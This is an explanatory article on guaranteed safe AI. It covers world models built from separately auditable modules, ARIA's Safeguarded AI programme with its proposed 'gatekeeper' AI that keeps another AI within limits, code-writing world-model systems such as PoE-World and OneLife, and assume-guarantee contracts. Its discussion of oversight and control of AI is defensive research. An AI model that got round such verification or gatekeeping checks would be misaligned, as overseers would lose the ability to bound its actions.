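# Compositional world models built from separately auditable modules

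## What is a modular world model, and why would anyone want one?

In AI safety, a world model is a formal description that can be used to work out what would happen if an AI system took a given action. A modular world model is built from smaller models, each describing a single mechanism or subsystem and short enough to read and test alone. Much of the interest in building them comes from people who want to prove mathematically that an AI system's actions are safe before it takes them. Such a proof relies on a world model, so someone has to vouch for that model's accuracy. A model detailed enough to be useful may be far too long for anyone to read, and dividing it into modules is one proposed solution.

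### A proof is about a model

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named this approach and described its usual structure in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee, produced by three components. The world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification formally states which outcomes are acceptable, in the vocabulary of the world model. The verifier checks the AI system against the specification, relative to the model, and issues a proof certificate or a bound on the probability of failure that outsiders can audit. Nobody needs to understand how the AI system works internally.

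One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. The specification requires it to refuse sequences that someone could use to produce a pathogen or a toxin. The world model relates molecular structure to disease, and the guarantee is that the risk from any sequence the machine accepts stays below a conservatively chosen bound. Without the world model, a proof could cover only which inputs lead to which outputs. It could not show that an accepted sequence is safe, because the harm happens in a body, and connecting the sequence to that harm requires a model of the body.

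Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from Level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, through several grades of testing, to Level 9, which gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and Level 10, which also requires the proof to be short enough for humans to check. They want at least Level 8 for strong guarantees. But the scale doesn't measure whether the world model is right. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objected that the approach only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches the real world well enough. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, added that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete symbolic rule sets, and that even if they did, good data on initial conditions would be very hard to get.

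*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the approach. It grants that the guarantees concern a model, but answers that the model can be useful without being exact. For example, a model that implies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true without predicting the temperature. The model must allow for everything the real system might do, even if it also allows for many things the system never will. Such a model is called a sound overapproximation. This is a fair reply, but it makes the auditor's job harder, because a possibility that the model's author forgot is harder to notice than a wrong number.

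Dalrymple and colleagues also quantify this dependence in a footnote. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each time step, and the verifier has proved the specification for n steps, then one should believe that the specification will hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90% over a hundred steps and about 37% over a thousand, even if the proof is flawless.

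Engineers have written adequate world models by hand where they know or control the surroundings, for instance for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, and scientists have done it for epidemics and particle collisions. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could write an accurate enough model wholly by hand for an AI system that deals directly with human users, the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem. A machine then has to learn or generate the model. One route they describe is to have language models write probabilistic programs, which are code that represents uncertainty explicitly and that people can at least read.

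That introduces a new weakness. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that many machine-learning methods are "prone to being confidently incorrect in novel situations". They wrote this about models learned directly from data, but the worry applies just as easily to a language model writing code. Its training data may include thousands of descriptions of how a reservoir behaves in an ordinary year and almost none of how one behaves in a year without precedent, yet the code it writes for both may look equally reliable. Unprecedented situations are also the ones to plan for. Dalrymple and colleagues tell readers to assume that conditions will drift from past data, since powerful AI is itself likely to create new ones.

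Someone who read the whole model could catch such errors, but it would be too large for anyone to read in full and hold in mind. In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, a 2023 explanation of an early version of the scheme, Kolly and Segerie compared the model it needed to a combination of Google Earth and two video games, and expected humans to verify it line by line. A commenter on the original proposal doubted that people evaluate even a few hundred lines of formal statements well.

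### Modules, interfaces and wiring

For example, a power station might draw its cooling water from a reservoir kept full by pumps that run on the station's electricity. An AI controller decides each hour how much of that electricity goes to the pumps and how much to customers. The safety specification might require that the chance of the station losing its cooling within a year stay below some small figure.

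One could write all this as a single model, or as two modules, one for the reservoir and one for the power station. The reservoir module tracks only the water level. Each hour, it adds the water the pumps bring in and subtracts what the station draws off. How much the pumps bring in depends on the electricity that reaches them. The power-station module relates cooling water to output. The station can run at full power with full cooling, but its operators have to reduce output when there is less.

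A module's interface is the declared list of its inputs from other modules and its outputs to them. The reservoir module takes in electricity for the pumps and a demand for cooling water, and outputs water. The power-station module takes in water, and outputs electricity and the demand for water. An interface can also include a contract, which consists of an assumption about the module's inputs and a guarantee about its outputs that holds if the assumption does. The wiring is a separate description of which outputs feed which inputs. In this example, the controller sits on the line from the station to the pumps. Joining the modules according to the wiring produces the composite, which is the whole model and the one the verifier's proof refers to.

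A modular world model is attractive because specialists can divide the work of inspecting it. A hydrologist can inspect the reservoir module without knowing anything about turbines, and an engineer can inspect the station module without knowing anything about rainfall. Module review means inspecting one module and its interface without running or analysing the composite. A composite check is any test, proof or measurement made on the joined model. The difference matters because module review can't reveal interaction effects, meaning behaviour of the composite, or of the real system, that nobody can infer from the modules taken singly. For example, neither module contains the feedback loop that occurs in a dry summer, when the reservoir level falls, the station gets less cooling and makes less electricity, the pumps slow down, and the level falls further.

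Boyd, Nowak and colleagues (2025), in *From monoliths to modules*, give the idea a precise form. Their basic object is a transducer, a step-by-step device with a memory. At each step it receives an input x while its memory is in some state r, and it emits an output y and moves to a new memory state r′, with a fixed probability T(y, r′ | x, r). A world model is a transducer whose inputs include an AI system's actions and whose outputs include what the system then observes. Now take another transducer U, with a memory s of its own, that receives both x and y and emits z. The composite of the two is again a transducer, and its probabilities are simply products:

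V(y, z, r′, s′ | x, r, s) = T(y, r′ | x, r) × U(z, s′ | x, y, s)

Other arrangements come from deleting dependencies. If U ignores x, for example, the two devices stand in series. (Boyd and colleagues use the word "interface" for something richer than a declared list: the full set of probabilities of output sequences given input sequences.)

Their worked example is an agent moving on a grid, with one transducer tracking its horizontal position and another its vertical position. On a 100 by 100 grid, each module has 100 memory states, for a total of 200, while a single undivided model would have 10,000. The gap grows quickly with the number of modules. Twenty modules of ten states each have 200 states to review, while their composite has 10²⁰. This saving is most of the case for modularity, but it comes from reading the modules separately. The composite is no smaller, and a check on it that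 ignores the modular structure has to cover every combination of module states.

This mathematics has two limits. Boyd and colleagues treat only feedforward networks, in which past outputs cannot influence future inputs, and leave circuits with loops to later work. The reservoir and the power station form a loop, so the mathematics doesn't cover even this toy case. The paper's main contribution also concerns splitting a large entangled model into simpler transducers without losing predictive power, rather than building a model from modules. Splitting would matter a good deal if the AI author delivers a single undivided model.

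### What the 2024 framework says about modules

It would be easy to credit *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* with a plan for AI-written, module-reviewed world models. What it contains is more scattered. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would bring if it worked:

- Level 0: no world model, only assumptions buried in the training data and the code.
- Level 1: a trained black-box simulator.
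- Level 2: a machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking whether it gives enough credence to particular models that humans have made.
- Level 3: one or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps generated with the help of machine learning, that human domain experts have fully audited.
- Level 4: models of real phenomena with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws.
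- Level 5: no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world.

Level 3 is the natural target for a model that AI writes and people check. Its definition requires a full audit by experts but doesn't specify how they would audit a model too big to read. The paper mentions parts that AI systems make and humans audit in their entirety, but this describes Level 5 on its separate scale for safety specifications.

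Verifying a model against the basic laws of physics would take immense computation. To reduce it, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest combining approximate models as "compositional modules of one another", much as science treats a fluid as molecules, molecules as atoms, and so on. These modules are stacked, with each giving a coarser account of the one beneath it. The reservoir and the power station are side by side instead, and neither approximates the other. A large world model would presumably need both kinds of connection. A stacked module can fail by summarising the one below it badly. Neighbouring modules can each be accurate and still be connected wrongly, or not be connected when they should be.

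The paper also allows different levels within a single system, with rigorous models of the engineering and weaker ones of the social surroundings. In the reservoir example, the pumps might be modelled at something close to Level 4, and the customers' demand for electricity much more loosely. To keep the human parts readable, the paper proposes nondeterministic models, which list the behaviours that people might show without attaching probabilities. The verifier then has to establish safety for every listed behaviour.

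### From open agency to Safeguarded AI

The plan to have AI write the model in pieces and people review them is older than the framework. David Dalrymple, who would later direct a British research programme on the subject, posted it online in December 2022 under the name davidad. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* described AI services called modellers, which would write detailed, compositional, hierarchical world models and so reduce the human share of the work to "something more like code review". A version-control system would record edits to the pieces of the model and which people had reviewed each one. LessWrong's *Open Agency Architecture* page credits the researcher Eric Drexler alongside Dalrymple.

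When the commenter pointed out that people have trouble with formal statements, davidad gave a few reasons for hope. The best formal descriptions might be surprisingly compact. AI assistants could help, though reading their output is no substitute for understanding the formal text. And Google, by davidad's account, runs on several billion lines of code, each reviewed by at least three people. The Google example is the most persuasive argument for modularity, since nobody there reads all the code either. But it is weaker evidence about world models than it looks, because Google's engineers can run their program and see whether it fails, while the author of a world model often can't stage the event the model is supposed to predict, especially an unprecedented one.

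Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, adopted the plan. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's founding thesis, Dalrymple (2024) proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI that would understand the consequences of another AI's actions and keep that AI within agreed limits. The mathematical models would serve as the root of trust, so teams of humans would have to audit them. Experts in different fields would build models that fit together. Dalrymple's examples all concern connections between these models, such as a lockdown changing the demand on the power grid and vaccine research changing the course of the epidemic.

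The thesis also restricted early applications to fields with a solid scientific consensus, where the main difficulty is the number of interacting parts. This is a sensible precaution against an AI author that models unfamiliar science badly. It helps less when familiar parts are combined in unfamiliar ways, which is common in problems with many parts.

In March 2024 ARIA held a two-day meeting of researchers in Birmingham on compositional world modelling. According to ARIA's *Programme Discussion Report* (2024), existing languages for digital twins, such as Modelica, are inadequate for expressing probabilistic models of real systems or tracking versions of those models, let alone for proving that a neural controller meets a specification. The participants, a group centred on researchers in a branch of mathematics called applied category theory, looked for an algebra in which systems, specifications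 and proofs could all be composed.

In November 2025, ARIA announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* that it was dropping the part of the programme meant to develop specialised AI for the workflow. Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, so many of the abilities the programme had meant to pay for would probably arrive anyway. The money went into tools instead. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann puts the sum at £18 million and gives another reason for the change. Timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

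The programme now aims to start with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet links that power grids and water systems now depend on. Ammann hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices, and lists water operations and electricity dispatch among possible applications. The programme is due to end in late 2027. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives its budget as £59 million and lists 22 theory projects, one of them led by Fernando Rosas, a co-author of *From monoliths to modules*. ARIA also describes an applied project on pharmaceutical supply chains. It says the project team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built a library of mathematical models of supply-chain processes.

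Compositional modelling and the reliance on human auditors survived all these changes. Ammann wants a common mathematical substrate in which people can combine many existing modelling languages. Ammann writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the surrounding assumptions, which people must understand and audit. A world model consists of such assumptions, so people must be able to audit it too.

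### Three claims in one

The proposal to build a world model from modules and review the modules combines three claims, and each could be true while the others are false.

**Each module can be reviewed.** A competent person or program, given one module and its interface, can find the faults that matter. For example, a hydrologist would notice that the reservoir module gets evaporation wrong. The comparison with code review gives this claim some support. The claim would fail if AI-written modules tended to seem plausible but be wrong, or if their faults were mostly omissions, such as leaving out the silt that builds up in a reservoir.

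**An error in one module stays bounded.** Reviewers will miss some errors, so it matters how far those errors spread. A module's gain is the factor by which it multiplies a lasting disturbance between its input and its output. If a lasting 10% shortfall in cooling water reduces a power station's electricity output by 5%, the station's gain is 0.5. Gains multiply along a chain of modules. In a loop, the error returns to the module where it started, so its final size depends on how the modules are connected as well as on that module. The formula (1 − ε)ⁿ can't predict this spread, because its ε describes the whole model, and calculating ε from the errors of separate modules requires already knowing how those errors spread.

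A safety guarantee requires that reviewed modules combine into a trustworthy whole, but they can fail to do so even when every module is flawless. Suppose the station returns its cooling water to the reservoir a few degrees warmer, and warmer water cools the station less well. If neither module's interface includes temperature, the hydrologist and the engineer can both in good conscience approve a composite model in which the reservoir never heats up.

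## Can AI systems write world models in this form today?

Language models can now write working world models as code for video games and other small simulated worlds. Some of those models consist of hundreds of short rules that a person could read one at a time. But the rules lack the declared interfaces and wiring of the reservoir model, and the way they combine makes it hard to judge a rule by reading it. Several of the strongest systems of 2026 have also gone back to writing one big program.

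### From one program to hundreds

The usual starting point is WorldCoder, published by Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis in 2024. Its agent, built on a language model, explores an unfamiliar environment and writes a Python program that predicts what each action will do. When a prediction is wrong, the agent repairs the program. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) credits WorldCoder with learning from little experience and adapting to new environments by editing its code.

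WorldCoder did well in simple grid worlds and badly in richer ones. In *PoE-World* (2025), Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, including Tang and Ellis from the WorldCoder team, tested it on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player climbs ladders and jumps over skulls to reach a key. WorldCoder produced fewer than 100 lines of code, which let the player fly around the map and fire bullets that the game doesn't have. Because the model was a single program, there was also no way to give less weight to one faulty part.

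They instead had the language model write hundreds of tiny programs, each covering one regularity. One program might encode the rule that a player who touches a skull dies, and another the rule that a player walking left on a platform moves two pixels per step. Neither program needs any code for what the other covers.

### How PoE-World builds a model

"PoE" stands for product of experts, a way of combining probability distributions by multiplying them. Here an expert is a short Python function. The system builds a model in five steps:

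1. Someone records less than a minute of play, and software turns each frame into a list of objects with positions and velocities. The play needn't be good. The Montezuma's Revenge recording never scores a point.
2. The system describes a few frames in words, for one type of object at a time, and asks a language model (GPT-4o) why the objects changed. A typical answer is that touching a ladder sets the player's vertical velocity to −4. The language model then turns each explanation into a Python function that changes one attribute.
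3. Each function becomes a probability distribution, with a peak at the value it sets and a little noise so that no value is impossible. For every attribute the function doesn't set, the distribution is even across all values.
4. An optimiser fits a weight for every function, all of them jointly, to make the recorded frames as probable as possible.
5. The system drops any function whose weight is below 0.01. It repeats the whole process as the agent plays and new frames arrive.

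For a single attribute f, such as the player's horizontal velocity, and a history h of frames and actions, the combined prediction is

p(f | h) = (1/Z) × p₁(f | h)^θ₁ × p₂(f | h)^θ₂ × …

Here p₁ is the first function's distribution, θ₁ is its weight, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A function with weight 0 has no effect. The probability of a whole frame is the product of the probabilities of its attributes.

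Piriyakulkij and colleagues connected the model to a planner that searched for good actions by simulating them, and allowed at most 3,000 steps of practice in the real game. They compared this system with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns by trial and error without a world model. They also built altered versions of both games without recording new demonstrations. The altered Pong had three balls and three opponents, and the altered Montezuma's Revenge had a rearranged map with more skulls. Pong scores are the difference in points when the game ends at 21, and any positive score in Montezuma's Revenge means the agent got the key.

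| Agent | Pong | Pong, altered | Montezuma's Revenge | Montezuma's Revenge, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | −20.7 | −20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder with planner | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World with planner | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

PoE-World lost at Pong, though by less than any other method given little practice. PPO overtook it after more than a million steps and eventually won easily. So ordinary reinforcement learning with far more data is better when practice is easy to get and rewards are frequent. Montezuma's Revenge gives no reward until the player has made at least about 100 correct moves, and PPO never scored in it. PoE-World's score of 100 in that game is less reliable than it looks, because the planner reached the key in only five of nine tries on the original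 map and four of nine on the altered one.

The results on the altered games are the best evidence for small rules, because rules learned on one map still worked when the same kinds of object appeared in a new arrangement. However, on random frames from Montezuma's Revenge, the model predicted the entire next frame correctly only 31% of the time, against 10% for WorldCoder. That was accurate enough to find a key, but a safety proof would need much higher accuracy.

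PoE-World also learns a few hard constraints that rule out impossible scenes. One requires a player on a rope to line up with the rope's centre. Like a composite check, these constraints apply to the combined prediction and not to any one rule. When Piriyakulkij and colleagues removed them, successes on the original map fell from five in nine tries to two in nine, while accuracy on random frames fell only from 31% to 30%. Nine tries is a very small sample, but the accuracy figure alone would not have revealed the drop in successes.

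### What a rule contributes depends on the other rules

Suppose an AI writes two rules for the reservoir, and both apply today. One gives an 80% chance that the level will fall tomorrow if there has been no rain for a week. The other gives the same chance if the sky has been clear for a week.

If both rules have weight 1, the product for "falls" is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and the product for "doesn't fall" is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.64 / 0.68, or about 94%, for "falls". This counts the same dry week twice, because a week of clear sky is a week without rain. The 94% could be correct if the two rules rested on separate evidence.

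Fitting the weights jointly corrects this. If the level really falls on 80% of such days, the fitted weights will add up to 1. With weights of ½ each, for example, the products are 0.8^½ × 0.8^½ = 0.8 and 0.2^½ × 0.2^½ = 0.2, so the prediction is again 80%.

The repair improves accuracy but makes individual modules harder to review. A hydrologist could read the dry-week rule and rightly approve it, but couldn't tell from its text why its weight should be a half. The weight is a half only because the clear-sky rule exists. If the two rules always apply together, the data can't determine how to split the weight between them, since 0.9 and 0.1 would fit equally well.

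Suppose the hydrologist deletes the clear-sky rule because it duplicates the dry-week rule. The dry-week rule is correct, but it still has weight one half, which reduces its odds from 4 to 1 to 2 to 1. The model now predicts a fall with a probability of 67% instead of the correct 80%. Someone has to refit the weights after every such edit, and each refit can change the effect of rules that reviewers have already approved.

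### Rules that predict only where they apply

OneLife, a successor to PoE-World, makes the scope of each rule explicit. In *One Life to Learn*, Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025) call the rules laws and give each a precondition and an effect. A law is active only when its precondition, a test of the current state and action, is true. Its effect is a probability distribution over the few attributes it governs. If the player steps right while a zombie steps left, the laws for player movement and zombie movement are active and the law for the player's inventory is not. The product for an attribute includes only the active laws that govern it, and fitting adjusts only those laws' weights.

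A precondition does more than the assumption in a contract, because a law whose precondition is false drops out of the calculation. A reviewer can see from the text when a law applies and can look for other laws that govern the same attribute. Preconditions don't remove double counting, because the calculation still multiplies the predictions of two active laws for the same attribute.

Khan and colleagues tested OneLife on Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, which they rebuilt as Crafter-OO so that a program could read its whole state. The agent had one life to explore the game, with no rewards and only general knowledge of the genre. For each attribute that changed from one step to the next, a language model proposed a law to explain the change.

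The main test measured whether the finished model could tell the true next state from 6 to 10 alternatives that broke the game's rules, such as by letting the player craft a pickaxe without the materials. In 16 of 23 scenarios, OneLife ranked the true state higher on average than PoE-World's method did. It put the true state first in 18.7% of cases, compared with 10.8% for PoE-World's method, 8.5% for a random model and none for WorldCoder, which assumes that the environment isn't random. OneLife and the PoE-World baseline explored and proposed laws in the same way, so OneLife's lead comes from how it fits and combines the laws.

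The lead is real, but 18.7% is low. The best model ranked an impossible state above what actually happened in more than four cases out of five. OneLife did better on a separate planning test, where it correctly predicted which of two plans would earn more in each of three scenarios. For example, it predicted that making a sword before fighting zombies would earn more than fighting them immediately. However, random guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

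Khan and colleagues argue that PoE-World's inactive rules add noise in complicated environments because they make uniform predictions about everything. But a uniform distribution cancels out when the product of the rules' predictions is rescaled, so in theory an inactive rule is harmless in both systems.

Abstaining matters more when a system averages its theories, as Bayesian statistics does. A Bayesian mixture adjusts its confidence in each theory according to how well that theory predicted the latest observation, so every theory has to predict everything. Confidence in a theory of reservoirs would fall if it predicted electricity demand badly. *Partial Bayesian Models for Guaranteed Safe AI*, an undated research poster by Burgess and Cohen, proposes partial models, which predict only when they are active. A weather model, for example, could be active only when the next observation concerns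 the weather.

Burgess proved that if the collection contains an accurate partial model, the mixture's predictions converge to accuracy at the times when that model is active. Convergence takes repeated experience, so the result gives little assurance about a situation that has arisen once or never. The larger goal is to bound the probability that an action leads to harm. Earlier work by Cohen and others showed how to do this by consulting only the most credible models, provided that the true model of the whole world is among the candidates. Burgess and Cohen want a similar bound under a much weaker assumption, but the poster lists part of the proof as unfinished.

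*Tycho* (2026) describes a practical version of the same idea, an agent for ARC-AGI-3, which is a benchmark of abstract games that come without instructions. The agent's world model is a program that predicts each cell of a grid and can mark a cell UNKNOWN. In one game, the final program predicted no cell incorrectly across 394 recorded moves, but it left at least one cell unknown for 20 of them, all on the same level. It therefore predicted the complete grid for 94.9% of moves overall and 77% of moves on that level. These figures measure how well the program fits moves the agent had already made, and they include only moves from successful attempts.

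An explicit UNKNOWN is useful in a safety proof because a verifier can treat it as "any value is possible", which keeps the model a sound overapproximation.

### Many newer systems write one program

*Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, June 2026) deliberately returns to a single program. The paper notes that several mechanisms often apply at the same spot in a game, such as a ladder, a platform and a passing skull, and that the outcome depends on which takes priority. A single program can state this order explicitly, whereas a product of rules leaves it at best implicit in the weights. This is a fair criticism of the many-rules approach, and it would also apply to the power station.

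Dong and colleagues' headline comparison heavily favours the single program, Mind-Studio. In Montezuma's Revenge, it predicted exactly where a chosen action would leave the player after eight frames 48.7% of the time, against 0.3% for PoE-World. Those runs used one particular language model as planner. With another planner, PoE-World scored 11% and Mind-Studio scored zero. When the researchers averaged results over all five planners and every available action, the figures were 19% and 9%. A language model that guessed the outcome without code scored 22%, mostly by correctly predicting that a player who does nothing stays put. In the headline runs, agents using Mind-Studio, PoE-World or the language model's guesses all reached five of eight subgoals.

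Results in the other games were just as uneven. In Assault, a shooting game, Mind-Studio averaged 91% and PoE-World 36%. In Alien, PoE-World was ahead on states from random play. Mind-Studio was also given a file of background information that included the positions of the maze walls, and PoE-World had to use a planner that wasn't its own. These results don't establish that one program beats many rules in general, but the many-rules design has no clear lead in accuracy.

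ARC-AGI-3 provides stronger evidence. In March 2026, frontier AI systems scored below 1% on it. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, May 2026) describes a coding agent that keeps a Python model of each game, tests it by replaying past moves, and simplifies it as it learns. With GPT-5.5, the agent solved 15 of the 25 public games. Its workspace has separate files for the game's dynamics, for reading and drawing the screen, and for planning. These are modules in a programmer's sense, but they divide the software by function, and all the game's mechanisms can still end up in one file.

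Two months later, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) tested which parts of the design mattered. With a newer model, GPT-5.6-sol, the full version completed all 183 levels of the public games, with an efficiency score of about 99% relative to people. But an agent that only had to keep its world model as text also completed every level at the highest effort setting, scoring 96% and using less than a third of the computing resources. With GPT-5.5, requiring the agent to write its world model as a program without supplying tools to check it lowered the score. The games were public before GPT-5.6-sol came out, so its training data may have included some of them.

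This undercuts the hope that capable AI systems will produce readable modules on their own because modules help them think. Anyone who wants a modular world model for auditing will have to ask for one, and building it will probably take extra resources. Pursuing performance may even favor models that are harder to audit. *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling* (2026) combines written rules with a neural network, and a reviewer can read only the rules. On medium-difficulty tasks in a crafting game, the combination with one language model was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 93.1% for the network alone and 86.8% for the rules alone.

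### What people still supply

PoE-World and OneLife both start from a ready-made list of objects. For PoE-World, Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to repair the object-detection software by hand for each game, which is why they tested only two. For OneLife, Khan and colleagues rebuilt an entire game to get a readable state. The agents for ARC-AGI-3 receive a grid of symbols and must decide for themselves what counts as an object, but the grid still shows everything on the screen without error.

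The world outside games doesn't come with such a list. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, argue that finding the right variables is a central part of scientific discovery. An AI that writes excellent rules about water level and electricity will still miss the warming reservoir if nobody has told it to track temperature.

So far, rules have been readable because people chose their vocabulary. Some systems do learn their own. *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (Baek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes one that takes pairs of raw observations and finds reusable operations that turn one into the other, without labels or a list of objects. It can combine these operations into longer programs than any behind its training examples. But the operations are abstract symbols that acquire meaning only through what a neural network does with them, so an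 auditor would receive a program written in undefined terms.

PoE-World and OneLife also assume that the features of the next state are independent of one another, given the past (PoE-World) or the current state and action (OneLife). The system can then calculate each feature's probabilities separately, but this leaves out some interactions between features.

### Tests outside video games

In the systems above, an AI mostly works out the rules by watching or playing. An AI writing a safety model would more often start from documents and expert descriptions. *Agent2World* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses a team of language-model agents for this task. One agent searches the web for missing background knowledge, a second writes the model, and two more test it. One tester runs small automated tests, and the other tries to carry out tasks inside the model. The second agent then fixes the problems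 they find.

One of Hu and colleagues' benchmarks consists of 103 planning problems in PDDL, a formal language that lists each action's preconditions (the conditions under which it is possible) and effects. A person can review a PDDL model one action at a time, so this benchmark is the closest of their tests to the modular form. A checker accepted 93% of the models they generated with GPT-4.1-mini as well-formed. They then scored the contents against reference models on a scale of 0 to 100, penalising both missing and spurious items. The models scored 87 for the basic vocabulary, 68 for effects and 64 for preconditions. Some of the mismatches may be legitimate alternatives, but the models were weakest on preconditions, which a safety proof relies on heavily.

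On 18 simulated physics environments, the generated code predicted the next state correctly 92% of the time when there was a short list of possible actions, and 36% of the time when the actions were continuous, like the force on a joint. In a set of 32 text games, about 90% of the generated games ran and about 15% could be won. GPT-4.1-mini is a small model from 2025, and current models would very likely do better.

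Hu and colleagues also examined the errors by hand. Early drafts had mostly superficial faults, such as functions with the wrong number of arguments. Rounds of testing removed these, and the remaining errors were increasingly about how the environment behaves. This is useful progress, but it leaves human reviewers with the hard cases, where the code runs properly but misrepresents the environment.

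In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (September 2026), Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues found the same limit in their own checks. They give a language model the rules of a small world in plain English and have it write the simulator. They accept the program if it runs without violating conditions declared in advance, and they can also require a second language model to find no fault with it. On three test worlds, including a queue of patients awaiting triage, the accepted programs were exactly right in all 24 of the 20-step simulations. When a much weaker language model wrote the code, the checks accepted every program, though none handled all the test cases correctly. Schwoebel and colleagues say their checks certify that the code works, not that its rules are correct, so a program that perfectly translates a wrong English description is still wrong.

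Few researchers have measured how closely world models match reality, which is the property that matters most. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the simulated environments that developers use to train and test AI agents, concludes that methods for checking the correctness of generated environments are well established, while methods for checking their fidelity remain under-researched.

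Epidemic modelling would be a good place to test this, because epidemiologists already assemble models from parts such as infection, recovery and vaccination. DARPA, the American defence research agency, set up the ASKEM programme to help experts extract models from scientific papers and code, then adapt and combine them. Because ASKEM was meant to assist experts, its success would be better evidence that AI can help modellers than that it can write a whole model that people only review.

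### Has anyone audited the rules?

One of the main arguments for writing world models as code is that people can read them. Khan and colleagues include models that are "interpretable, editable, and verifiable by humans" among the field's aims. Yet the main experiments on PoE-World, OneLife and their successors measure predictions, plans and game scores. None tests how many faults independent reviewers can find in the rules. The closest is the error analysis in Agent2World, which the researchers did on their own system.

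These models are also small enough for one person to read in full. PoE-World's model of Montezuma's Revenge is a little over 4,000 lines long. The argument for module review applies to models too large for anyone to read in full, and none of these systems has produced one.

PoE-World's published rules can be hard to check by reading the code. One rule sets the player's horizontal velocity to −1 if the player presses nothing and is touching a conveyor belt. Anyone who knows the game can check whether the belts carry players to the left. But the code also sets a threshold of 0.6 for how much contact counts as touching, where similar rules use 0.3 or 1.0, and nobody can tell by reading whether 0.6 is right. The code also doesn't include the rule's weight.

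## When does checking every module prove something about the whole?

Showing that every module of a world model keeps its contract proves a property of the whole model only when two other conditions are met. Someone must check that the contracts fit together along the wiring, and the property must be one that a module can break only at a definite moment. Computer scientists have used this method, called assume-guarantee reasoning, since the 1980s. It works for a claim such as "cooling never falls below 80%", but it can fail for claims about eventual recovery, secrecy or probabilities.

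### A module with a contract

Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, set out a general version of the method, with funding from ARIA. In their simplest case each module is a Moore machine, which has a set of states and two functions:

- The update u(s, i) gives the next state when the machine is in state s and receives input i.
- The view v(s) gives the output in state s.

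The output depends only on the current state, so an input can't affect the output until the next step. Boyd and colleagues' transducers don't have this delay, and the delay matters in loops.

In a crude version of the reservoir and the power station, r is the cooling water the reservoir supplies and p is the station's electricity output, each as a fraction of normal. Each hour, the reservoir's operators release as much water as the pumps brought in the hour before. If the pumps now receive a fraction e of their normal electricity, r will equal e next hour. So the reservoir's state is r, its update is u(r, e) = e, and its view is v(r) = r. Similarly, the station's output next hour equals the fraction of normal cooling it receives now.

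A reviewer works with three statements: the contract's assumption α about the inputs, its guarantee γ about the output, and a third statement, φ, that says which internal states are safe. The module keeps its contract if two implications hold:

φ(s) and α(i) ⇒ φ(u(s, i))

φ(s) ⇒ γ(v(s))

The first implication means that an acceptable input always takes a safe state to another safe state. The second means that the output meets the guarantee in every safe state. For the reservoir, φ can be "r is at least 0.8", α can be "e is at least 0.8", and γ can be "the water supplied is at least 0.8". Both implications are then obvious, as are the matching ones for the station.

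In a realistic module, choosing φ is most of the work. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall, moving at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but it isn't in a safe state. Similarly, a nearly empty reservoir might supply full cooling for one more hour. A reviewer who counted every level above zero as safe would find that the first implication fails.

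### The wiring needs a check of its own

The wiring also consists of two functions. One selects the composite's outputs from the modules' outputs, and the other calculates each module's inputs from the modules' outputs and the external inputs. Mathematicians call such a pair a lens. A Moore machine is a lens too, since its view carries information out and its update brings information in. Capucci and Myers can therefore give the wiring a contract in the same way they give one to a module.

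In the example, the outside input is the AI controller's decision. Let a be the fraction of the pumps' share of electricity that the controller sends them. The pumps receive a × p, and the station receives r. The composite's output is r, because the safety specification is about cooling.

Now write α₁ to αₙ and γ₁ to γₙ for the assumptions and guarantees of n modules, and α and γ for those of the composite. The wiring passes its check if

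γ₁ and … and γₙ and α ⇒ α₁ and … and αₙ

γ₁ and … and γₙ ⇒ γ

The wiring passes the check if the modules' guarantees and the outside assumption α together imply every module's assumption, and the modules' guarantees imply the composite's guarantee γ. Under Capucci and Myers's composition rule, if the wiring passes and every module keeps its contract, the composite keeps its contract too. Its outputs will then always satisfy γ, provided every module starts in a safe state and the outside inputs always satisfy α.

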